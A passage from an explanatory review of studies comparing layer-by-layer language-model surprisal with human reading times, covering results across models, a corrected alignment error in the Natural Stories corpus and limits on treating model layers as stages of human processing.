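For gaze duration, predictive depth was greater for the readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models, by 0.024 on average, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. Two Gemma models account for more than 60% of the difference, and the results for all 12 models come from the same readers and the same 12 texts, so they aren't independent tests. For total reading time, the difference between the groups was only 0.003. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that less proficient readers may turn to context sooner, when they can't recognize a word at once.

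The difference between the two measures was more consistent. Total reading time had greater predictive depth than gaze duration in all 12 models for the proficient group and in 10 of the 12 for the other group. This supports the idea that measures covering more of the reading process match later layers.

To test the advantage of inner layers on new text, Hayakawa and Saggion also chose the best layer on 11 texts and predicted gaze durations on the twelfth, repeating this for each text. The chosen layer did better than the last layer in 21 of 24 combinations of model and reader group, but the improvements were small. In the best case, adding surprisal reduced the average error from about 9.0% to 8.7%. In an example from Llama 3.1 70B, the word "sleep" had a surprisal of 13.0 at the chosen layer and 1.3 at the last, but the regressions based on the two layers predicted gaze durations only about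 3% apart.

### From matching readers to explaining a model

A good fit to reading times doesn't show how a model computes its probabilities. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that psycholinguists have come to treat language models as interchangeable sources of surprisal, although the models compute it in very different ways. Besides comparing probability curves, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked tokens at each layer were real English words. In Pythia-160M, the share started near zero and rose to a plateau. In RoBERTa, it started high, fell in the middle layers and recovered. In GPT-2, it stayed fairly high but dipped just before the output.

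A defender of surprisal theory could reply that these differences are irrelevant because the theory concerns only the final probability. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues respond that a theory tested this way explains little about how people understand sentences. The defender's reply doesn't work for layer-by-layer studies, because they use the intermediate values, which depend on the model and the readout as well as the text.

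A mistake in the Natural Stories corpus shows the risk of relying on fit alone. The original self-paced reading times were misaligned with the words by one position until the corpus's maintainers corrected them in May 2025, yet many published studies had found that surprisal predicted the misaligned times. With the tuned lens and the same 14 models, the gain in the first fifth of the layers was 16.9 in the earlier version of the 2025 layer study and 8.9 in the published version, which used the corrected data. The misaligned times had apparently given a better fit, perhaps because much of a word's difficulty shows up on the next word. Early layers fitted best in both versions.

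Which layer best matches people also depends on the task they perform. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa with people's completions of unfinished sentences, and the last layer matched best in all three models. Reading times usually match earlier layers better. If the best match depends on the task, a model's middle layers can't be "more human" in general.

The match does show that some intermediate readouts contain information about reading difficulty that the final surprisal lacks. That information may be as simple as how predictable a word is from the one before it. Hayakawa and Saggion caution against equating layers with stages of human thought, and these studies don't show that the model's later layers use the predictions decoded from earlier ones. Surprisal can also fall late because the model is converting a finished result into the coordinates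 of the output, as in Qwen's multiplication, and a correlation with reading times would not reveal whether this had happened.

Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. If readers slowed down on the words that needed more computation, that would count against Levy's claim that only the probability matters. To apply the result to the model, researchers would also have to show by intervention, such as patching, that the model computes its predictions for those words later.
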